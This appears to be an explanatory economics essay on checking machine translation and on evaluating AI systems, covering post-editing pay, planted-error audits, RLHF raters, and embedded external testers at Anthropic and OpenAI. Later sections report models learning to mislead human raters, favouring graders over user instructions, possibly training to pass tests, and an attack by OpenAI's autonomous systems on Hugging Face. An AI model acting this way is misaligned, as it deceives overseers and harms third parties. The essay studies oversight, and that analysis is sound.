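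The firm needs only a rough estimate of b. With these numbers, the check is worth buying whenever b is above about 15%, so a firm will buy it whether it guesses 16% or 60%. Some firms will overestimate b and buy too many checks. A firm that still thinks of machine translation as it was in 2010 might put b at 50% when it is really 5%, and would then pay £40 to save £13.50 on average.

### Better machines and higher stakes

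Comparing a translated leaflet with its original takes about the same time whether the translation contains one mistake or none, so better software barely lowers the cost of a check. But the saving from a check shrinks in proportion to b. The table shows how large the possible loss must be before a £40 check that finds 90% of errors is worth buying.

| Chance of a serious error | Smallest loss that justifies the check |
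|---|---|
| 20% | £222 |
| 5% | £889 |
| 1% | £4,444 |
| 0.1% | £44,444 |

Suppose a client has 1,000 machine-translated texts a year, and an error would cost more than £222 in 300 of them and more than £4,444 in 20. When the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the number worth checking falls from 300 to 20, so the client would need 15 times as many texts to keep its checkers as busy as before. Cheap translation does increase volume, but many of the extra texts are ones nobody thought worth translating at the old price, so mistakes in them probably matter little.

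Machines also take over texts with higher stakes. If a mistake in a contract could cost £50,000, a check that finds 90% of errors saves an average of £450 per contract, even when only one contract in a hundred contains such a mistake. As machines improve, demand for checking therefore shifts from routine texts to a smaller number of important ones. Some translators already describe this shift. In the Ara Balears newspaper article *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession*, Cuennet, who translates from German into French for Swiss clients, reports that he still receives difficult texts but no longer easy ones, and his total workload has fallen.

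According to the same article, more natural output hides its errors from everyone except expert readers. This lowers d in the formula. If an ordinary reviewer now finds half the errors instead of 90%, her check of the warranty leaflet saves £30, so it is no longer worth £40. A specialist who still finds 90% is worth hiring at up to £54, but only if the firm can tell her from the ordinary reviewer.

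For a long text, the firm can pay to check only the pages where mistakes could do the most harm. If the mixer manual has 1,000 words of safety warnings, the firm can have a linguist compare those with the English and leave the cleaning schedule unchecked. This lowers the price by 95% compared with checking the whole manual, and still covers most of the possible loss.

### What post-editors earn

Buyers already pay people to check and correct machine output, a service called post-editing, and its prices show what buyers currently think such checks are worth. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) reports the Belgian part of a survey of freelancers, which drew 176 valid responses in summer 2024. The table gives the average rates agencies paid for the four most common language pairs, in euro cents per word.

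| Languages | Translation | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 9 | 5 |
| Dutch to French | 10 | 6 |
| English to Dutch | 9 | 5 |
| French to Dutch | 9 | 5 |

Each post-editing figure is an average of only five to twelve people's rates, but the paired figures agree closely. Agencies that paid by the word typically offered 3 cents a word for checking another person's translation. Most agencies cut the rate for sentences that resemble earlier translations, so actual pay for post-editing is often lower than the rates in the table.

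At 5 cents a word instead of 9, a translator has to work 1.8 times as fast to earn the same per hour. Petr Čermoch described to the Financial Times a cut in subtitling rates from $5 to $1.50 a minute, which requires him to work 3.3 times as fast. A 45-minute episode now pays $67.50 instead of $225. To earn $25 an hour, he could once spend nine hours on it but now has 2.7, including the 45 minutes it takes to watch. Another translator told the newspaper that agencies had cut their rates per word for legal, financial and academic texts by about half.

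Clients seldom buy post-editing directly from the post-editor. Of the 70 Belgian respondents who gave details, 80% post-edited for agencies and 16% for direct clients. So the agency usually decides how much checking a text gets. It knows its machines' error rate better than the client does, but it bears only part of the loss from a mistake, so it may buy less checking than a well-informed client would.

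Only 21% of the Belgian freelancers were satisfied with what they earned from agencies for post-editing, the lowest figure in the survey, compared with 33% for translation. In the British survey of 381 ITI members, experienced translators did less post-editing than others, and only a quarter of members felt fairly paid for their experience (ITI, *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability*, 2026). If experienced translators are better at finding errors, agencies are buying post-editing disproportionately from people who are less able to find them.

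### Effort and hurry

The lower rate is based on the assumption that correcting a draft is much quicker than translating from scratch. If a translator covers 500 words an hour either way, she earns €45 an hour translating and €25 post-editing.

Whether post-editing is quicker than translating from scratch depends on the draft and on how thorough the translator is. Mark Rawson, the translator in Taiwan, said he found checking two or three times harder than translating because he has to study the original and the machine's version at once. Palmer notes, without giving figures, that earlier research did not always find that post-editing saved time, and that many translators have had projects in which it took more effort than a fresh translation. She also argues that a translator who starts from the original weighs several possible wordings, while one who starts from a draft tends to stay close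 to it. In an interview published by the University of Groningen (2025), the translation researcher Ana Guerberof Arenas described literary post-editing that came out too poor to publish, and said that top translators are not keen to correct bad machine output.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people who dislike post-editing. Agencies do find freelancers who accept 5 cents a word, which would be hard to explain if careful post-editing always took as long as translation. Either the drafts save some of these freelancers time or some of them are not careful, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

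Payment by the word also rewards skimming. At 5 cents a word, a post-editor earns €1,000 for the mixer manual whether they spend 40 hours comparing every sentence with the original or two hours reading only the Turkish. A translator told the Financial Times that she found it exhausting to rush to protect her hourly income while not daring to let an error through.

Post-editors know that payment by the word causes hasty checking. In the Belgian survey, 59 of the 81 who answered thought an hourly rate suited the work best, but agency jobs paid by the word outnumbered hourly ones by about seven to one. Hourly pay would remove the reason to rush, but an agency billed for ten hours cannot easily tell whether all of them went into careful comparison. A price per word protects the agency's budget and leaves the client with the risk of a hasty check.

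### Checking the checker

Checking is itself a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. The linguist knows how carefully she read the leaflet, but the client sees only a Turkish file with a few changes or none. If the translation had no errors, a careful comparison with the original and a quick glance produce the same file.

A linguist who checks a translation can cheat in all the ways open to any seller whose client needs advice. She can skim the text and bill for a full comparison. She can also make needless changes, because a client who sees many corrections may conclude that the check was thorough. Palmer reports that some agencies pay only for the passages a post-editor alters, which encourages needless changes.

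Suppose that careful work costs the linguist £30 more in time than skimming, and that the agency re-checks 5% of her jobs. If the re-check always catches skimming, then skimming would lose her 5% of the penalty on average, so the penalty must be at least £600 to make it unprofitable. No freelancer would agree to a £600 fine on a £40 job. The agency can instead stop sending her work, which deters skimming if she expects at least 60 more jobs at a profit of £10 each.

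In practice a re-check can catch a linguist only if she missed an error, and most leaflets contain none. Suppose a careful check finds 90% of serious errors and a skim finds 30%. If one leaflet in five contains an error, a careful linguist misses an error in 2% of her jobs and a skimmer in 14%. With 5% of jobs re-checked, skimming raises a linguist's chance of getting caught by only 0.6 percentage points, so the penalty has to be £5,000 to deter it. If the software improves until only one leaflet in fifty contains an error, a skimmer has fewer errors to miss and is harder to catch, so the penalty has to be £50,000.

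Agencies could get round this by planting errors. If every tenth draft contains one deliberate mistake, the skimmer misses 70% of the planted mistakes and the careful linguist 10%, and a penalty of £500 is enough. The agency knows where the mistake is and can remove it before delivery. Even the firm in Leeds, which knows no Turkish, could change a bolt setting from 40 to 45 in the machine's draft, send the draft to an independent linguist, and see whether she corrects it. A correction would show that she compared the numbers, though not that she would notice a wrong verb.

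### The case that checking becomes scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human checking will become the main limit on what an economy full of AI can produce. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work that people do.) Their model is theoretical, and they do not test its predictions on data. It assumes that computing power keeps growing while human time does not, so the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of checking it.

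In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine costs less than a person's wage. It has the result checked when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay for safety. A check costs w × t / S, where w is the expert's wage, S is her experience, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the work is good. A programming error shows up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to recognize. A mistranslated bolt setting might be noticed within weeks of the first installation, while an ambiguous clause in a translated contract can go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute. Catalini and colleagues count this waiting time as a cost because the person who approves the work is answerable for it until then.

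Experience makes checking faster but also more expensive. Suppose checking speed rises in proportion to experience, and wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5. An expert with four times the experience then works four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will hire such experts where failure is expensive and someone is legally liable for it, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and will use AI output unchecked elsewhere.

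Catalini and colleagues also expect checkers to become rarer, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and firms that automate junior tasks stop training the next generation of experts. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Palmer has a similar worry about translation, where many newcomers start out doing only post-editing and get little practice at forming their own translations.

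Agencies pay little for careful checking, although it is supposed to be scarce and scarce inputs usually command high prices. Post-editing rates are about half of translation rates, and in subtitling the switch to post-editing came with a 70% cut. The low pay makes sense if agencies' clients cannot tell a careful check from a skim, because agencies then have no reason to pay more for care, however much the readers of the translation need it. Catalini and colleagues predict the same problem on a larger scale for the work of AI agents, a lemons market in which cheap, unaudited output crowds out checked output because buyers can't tell them apart. Their theory therefore implies that society will need more checking, but not that checkers will earn more. Higher pay would require buyers to see the quality of the check or bear the losses when it fails.

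Buyers often bear only part of the cost of an error. Suppose an error in the safety warnings would cost the firm in Leeds £300 and injured bakers £2,700, and one translation in ten contains such an error. A check that finds 90% of errors saves the firm £27 per translation on average, and saves the firm and the bakers £270 in total. If the check costs £40, the firm does not buy it. Catalini and colleagues show that AI deployers who bear only a fraction of the harm check too little, and that checking can fall to nothing as that fraction approaches zero.

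They expect the market to respond by selling insured results. An agency that promised to cover the firm's whole £300 loss on the warranty leaflet would expect to pay out £60 a leaflet without a check. With the £40 check, it would expect to pay out £6, for a total cost of £46. It would therefore buy the check, and the client would not need to estimate error rates. The scheme fails if clients rarely discover errors. If they discover only one in ten, the agency expects to pay out £6 without checking and has no reason to spend £40 on the check.

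### Software as a checker

One objection to this theory is that AI can check translations too. Translation companies already have quality estimation software, which scores a translation without a human version to compare it with, and general language models can do the same. This could make human checking far cheaper by directing it to the doubtful passages.

Suppose the software marks a tenth of the leaflet for the linguist to read, which cuts the cost of her check from £40 to £4. If the serious error is in the marked passages 60% of the time and she finds 90% of those, the check saves an average of 0.54 × 0.2 × £300, or £32.40. After paying her, the firm is £28.40 better off, compared with £14 for the full check. Partial checks are worth buying as long as at least one leaflet in forty contains a serious error. More texts would then be checked, but each would take a tenth of the hours, so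 checkers would have less work unless the number of texts checked grew about tenfold.

The calculation depends on how many of the translating machine's errors the software catches. Catalini and colleagues warn that a producer and a checker trained on similar material tend to share blind spots, so using AI to check AI can create false confidence. If the software catches 60% of errors in a test but only 20% of those made by a closely related model, the partial check actually leaves the firm £6.80 better off. The full check would have been the better choice, but the test result would have persuaded the firm that the partial check was.

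Results from the 2026 translation contest suggest that the problem is real, though they don't measure its size. One automatic judge ranked post-edited texts first, while the human judges preferred translations written from scratch. A judge that favours text resembling machine output would produce this result. The ranking may also reflect something the people missed, since human evaluators often disagree with one another. The software that picked fluent Russian over correct Kazakh made a more obvious mistake.

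A client can run a crude version of such a check for free by having a different program translate the Turkish back into English. If a dose has changed from micrograms to milligrams, the English will still contain the wrong unit, and anyone can spot it. The method works much less well on ambiguous phrases. In the French legal document that Ariella Baltié reviewed, a machine had translated "Madame X, épouse Y", which means that she was Y's wife, as saying that she was marrying him. Translated back into French, "Mrs X marries Y" becomes "Madame X épouse Y". This differs from the original by only a comma, so the check would seem to confirm the mistranslation.

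Using a checker from a different developer should reduce the overlap in errors, though models trained on much the same public text may still fail in the same places. Agencies could measure the overlap by taking errors that human reviewers found in one system's output, running several automatic checkers over the same texts, and counting how many each one caught. A client choosing a checker should ask for that figure, because a general accuracy score is a poor guide to how well the checker catches errors from the client's own system.

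### Doing without

Buyers may also decide that they don't need a check, like the companies that have begun to drop post-editing. This is sensible when b × L is small, which becomes true of more texts as the software improves. It is a mistake for clients who have underestimated b.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, work that is too expensive to check produces no value and uses up resources, so an economy that relies on it appears productive while its real output stagnates. This assumption is too strong for translation. Even at the high error rate in the example, four out of five unchecked leaflets serve their purpose. Unchecked work is worth less than checked work on average, and how much less depends on b and L, which differ greatly between a help article and a consent form.

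Human checking can grow quickly and still not keep up with output. At a company where He and colleagues studied 802 developers, the monthly number of code changes per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If those shares apply to those monthly figures, reviewed changes rose by roughly 60%, from about 19 to 30 per developer, while unreviewed changes rose sixfold, from about 2.3 to 14.2.

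That growth is less likely in translation, because a client needs only one Turkish manual per edition and has nobody on staff who can review it.

### When the law requires a check

Catalini and colleagues argue that governments can create demand for verification by making firms answer for failures. An American healthcare rule creates that demand directly by requiring the check. The rule, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to health programmes that receive federal money. They may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

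These conditions pick out much the same texts as the formula. Critical texts and texts that must be accurate have a high L, and complex or technical language raises b. The hospital no longer has to estimate either figure, and it must buy the review even if it thinks its software is excellent. The patient, who would bear much of the harm from a bad translation, pays nothing because the rule requires language help to be free.

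The rule specifies who reviews the translation but not how thoroughly, so a hospital that buys the cheapest review may get a skim. A separate paragraph requires language help to be accurate and timely, which gives the hospital a reason to care about the quality of the review, but only if someone discovers an error and complains.

HHS, the US health department, wrote the rule in 2024. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the department had reviewed the research and concluded that every study found error rates too high for use in health settings. Those studies tested older systems than the ones that now score close to professionals on ordinary written text. The rule makes no allowance for improvement, and a better AI checker would not satisfy it because the reviewer must be human. It may eventually require hospitals to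 pay for reviews that cost more than they save. There is no good evidence that machines have reached that point, because the translation contests have not included medical leaflets.

The review requirement was still in the Code on 20 July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the remaining protections, including those based on national origin, which US civil rights law uses to protect people who speak little English. In July, HHS changed its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, so that a practice no longer breaks them merely because it affects one group worse than another. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that this change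 applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal the duty to review translations. It may still be a sign that HHS will pursue fewer complaints about language access.

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or help officials assess asylum claims. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. That person must also be aware that people tend to trust a machine's output automatically. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

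The Act does not list translation as a high-risk use, and its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can fall outside the high-risk category. An asylum office might therefore be free to rely on an unchecked machine translation of a claimant's papers, even though one wrong date could decide the case.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Even after those dates, a company that publishes a machine-translated manual will have no duty under the Act to have a translator check it first.

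## Judging AI systems and those who test them

A firm that doubts a translated leaflet can pay a linguist to read it. The software that produced the leaflet is harder to judge, because its reliability is its average performance over thousands of texts, most of them not yet written. A bank buying a program to screen loan applications has the same difficulty. Safety is even harder to judge, since a system can serve every customer well and still harm other people.

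### A market with bad AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market for AI systems and had 330 people shop in it online. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether a lender should approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents. People could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. People usually get 50–60% of such questions right, while the good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%.

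Each group had ten AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a passing score, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system can do well in tests and badly in use. A last group of 30 people, with nine bad systems, also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified all the bad ones.

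The table shows how often a sensible shopper could expect the AI to be right. Someone who is right 55% of the time without the AI should use it only when the figure is above 55%.

| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | Accuracy scores | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 90% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

People handed over fewer decisions when more systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. In the groups without full information, they handed over 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of experience barely corrected these errors.

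Accuracy scores didn't change how often people used the AI, but they helped people avoid bad systems. These crude scores helped most when the market had the fewest bad systems. With three bad systems, they added about 36 coins per ten decisions, or 1.2 more right answers. With six, they added 24 coins, and with nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The people with full information could pick out the one good system every time, yet they used it for only 58% of their decisions and each lost about 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected. Some probably trusted their own judgement too much or disliked giving up control. A seller of a good system can lose customers even after proving that it is good.

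Real markets are probably harder for buyers than the experiment was. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, while the firm in Leeds seldom finds out. The bad systems were also wrong so often that anyone who recognised one could have done very well by reversing its yes-or-no answers. A poor commercial system is wrong only some of the time, which makes it much harder to spot. Prices were fixed and there were no real sellers, so the experiment tests how buyers behave in a lemons market but not whether good sellers leave.

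### When raters cannot judge the answers

Difficulty in judging quality can also affect an AI system before anyone buys it. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers and choose the one they think is better. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model until its answers score well with that program. This training favours the answers raters prefer, so it favours correct answers only if raters can recognise them.

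Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one. Those who notice the error pick the correct answer, and those who miss it pick the wrong one. If raters notice 40% of such errors, the wrong answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and training moves the model towards confident wrong answers. Hiring a thousand such raters instead of ten doesn't help, because it only makes the 60% estimate more precise. The developer needs raters who notice more errors, or has to give raters more time.

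In a lemons market, good sellers leave, but with AI systems the product itself gets worse in ways nobody can see, even if neither the developer nor the raters intend it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training can make people more likely to approve a model's answers without making the answers more often correct. The models were trained on questions about a long passage and on short programming problems, and people had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The models were small by today's standards, and raters with an hour for each answer would have caught more errors. But commercial raters also work under time pressure, as do post-editors paid by the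 word.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists in far stronger models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the group's joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues, though this wording does not specify how often they do. The grader may now be another program, so better human raters would solve only part of the problem. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that developers publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

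Raters probably miss the fewest errors where a computer can check the answer, as it can with programs and proofs. They probably miss the most in advice, summaries and translations, which customers also find hard to judge. Developers can measure how often raters miss errors by adding answers they know to be wrong to the raters' work, as an agency might plant errors to test a post-editor.

### Who would buy a test

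A single customer rarely gains enough from testing a system before buying it to justify paying for the test. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and would be worth $50 to each of 100,000 customers. Together they would gain $5 million, but no single customer will spend $1 million to gain $50, and once somebody publishes the result, everyone else can read it free. The money therefore has to come from developers, donors and governments.

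Developers may invite outside testers to find faults before the public does, or to satisfy critics. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason. The company says it cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. The aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand, which is a form of information asymmetry.

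Public pressure also played a part. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The promise came just after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after Anthropic had announced a similar programme.

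Until recently, outside testers usually got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses a great deal, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before customers see it. Many also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Both are reasons to put testers inside the company, although Apollo Research does such work itself and would gain from more of it.

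### Three arrangements

The three main arrangements differ in who pays, who picks the tester and who decides what the public can read.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors | OpenAI covers computing; at least one assessor takes no fee | British taxpayers |
| Who chooses the tester | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also vets staff | The government, but developers decide whether to give access |
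| Who controls publication | METR, with redactions Anthropic can require | The assessors, with redactions and limits on some results | The institute for its own reports, within its agreements with developers |

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is funded by donations. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

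The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These rights soon mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help rival developers. METR could only list what it was and wasn't allowed to discuss. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it, so the evaluation is itself a credence good. METR's earlier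 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions affected its conclusions.

METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A tester afraid of Anthropic would probably have kept quiet about that. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall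 conclusion in both reviews, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it rejected one.

In September, before the six staff moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to decline the audit. This is a fair objection to calling METR a regulator, but a weaker reason to doubt its findings.

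In November, OpenAI announced its arrangement with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms vary by group. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing and equipment and approves the staff. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

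Apollo also faces limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

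Goodfire, by contrast, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This work may well make models safer, but customers learn little from it.

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the British government. No developer pays or picks its staff, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its access depends on developers' consent. The institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests, and they published a joint technical report in November 2024, four weeks after the model went on sale.

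Much of what the public learns from such tests still comes through the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it reports outside testers' findings in its release documents "where possible and relevant". The testers work under non-disclosure terms, and OpenAI has the final say over those documents.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

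The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the report.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

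Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Presumably the owners expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

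The trial changed several things together, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. It also took place in one state, where the regulator already had the power to punish. More importantly, a technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but Cotra points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. An AI evaluator could therefore reach a convenient conclusion without falsifying any numbers.

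The closest AI parallel to the old Gujarat system is Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture has a reputation to protect, but Gujarat's auditors did too. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better but that neither exists yet.

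METR and Transluce don't depend on fees, so the Gujarat result applies to them less directly. But they do depend on access, and a tester that offends a developer could lose the work that makes it useful. This could influence its judgement even if the developer pays it nothing.

Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified groups. Repeat measurement is more practical. Two groups could examine the same claim about a model without seeing each other's work until both had finished. The two governments did something similar when each ran its own tests on the same Claude model.

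### Competition or compulsion

Many people expect competition to reward safe developers. Customers leave a supplier whose product keeps failing, and large companies can run trials before they sign. Mowshowitz acknowledges that nobody forced OpenAI to admit outsiders, and Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some training after a series of incidents.

Economic theory supports part of this. Suppose ten developers have safety levels from 1 to 10 and can prove them for free. If customers assume that a developer that publishes nothing is average, at 5.5, the five above that will publish their results. The other five average 3, so levels 4 and 5 publish too, and this continues until only the worst is silent. This reverses Akerlof's spiral, in which the best sellers left the market first. Something similar happened in September, when Anthropic promised embedded evaluators and Altman soon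 promised the same.

But a promise is easy to copy if customers cannot see what it covers. "Embedded" now describes both six METR staff with broad internal access and a six-week pilot whose participants say they don't have such access. The word is becoming as vague as "post-editing", and a developer that gives testers more access gets little extra credit from most buyers. Erlei and colleagues' review of earlier research finds the same weakness in voluntary food labelling. Companies disclose favourable nutrition facts and leave out the rest, while compulsory labels also expose the bad products.

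Reputation is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose one system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic failure and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance. Over ten years, the first has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second a 99.9% chance. Customers would probably see two clean records and have no reason to pay more for the safer system.

Even customers who knew exactly how safe each AI system was would buy too little safety, because much of the harm falls on other people. The bakers injured by a bad manual were harmed this way, and so was Hugging Face, which did not choose the OpenAI systems that attacked it. Better information cannot fix this, so governments would have to require safeguards or make developers pay for the harm.

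It is hard to decide what safety rules should require. Cotra worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, since companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could prove false. Compulsory tests can also have bad side effects. Erlei and colleagues note that visible hygiene grades improved restaurants, but published scores for doctors and hospitals led some to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, a developer that must pass a particular test could train its models for that test.

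Competition is probably enough for everyday reliability, because customers use a system often and notice most failures. The case for legal requirements is much stronger for rare disasters and for harm to people who don't use the system. Governments could act on both before the science of AI risk is settled, without deciding how safe a model must be. They could already require developers to admit testers, pay those testers from a common fund, and let a third party rule on disputed redactions.

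Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. It has thought about the problem more than most governments have, but it is also one of the companies the evaluators would examine. In the Gujarat trial, the plants under the new rules had no say in who audited them.
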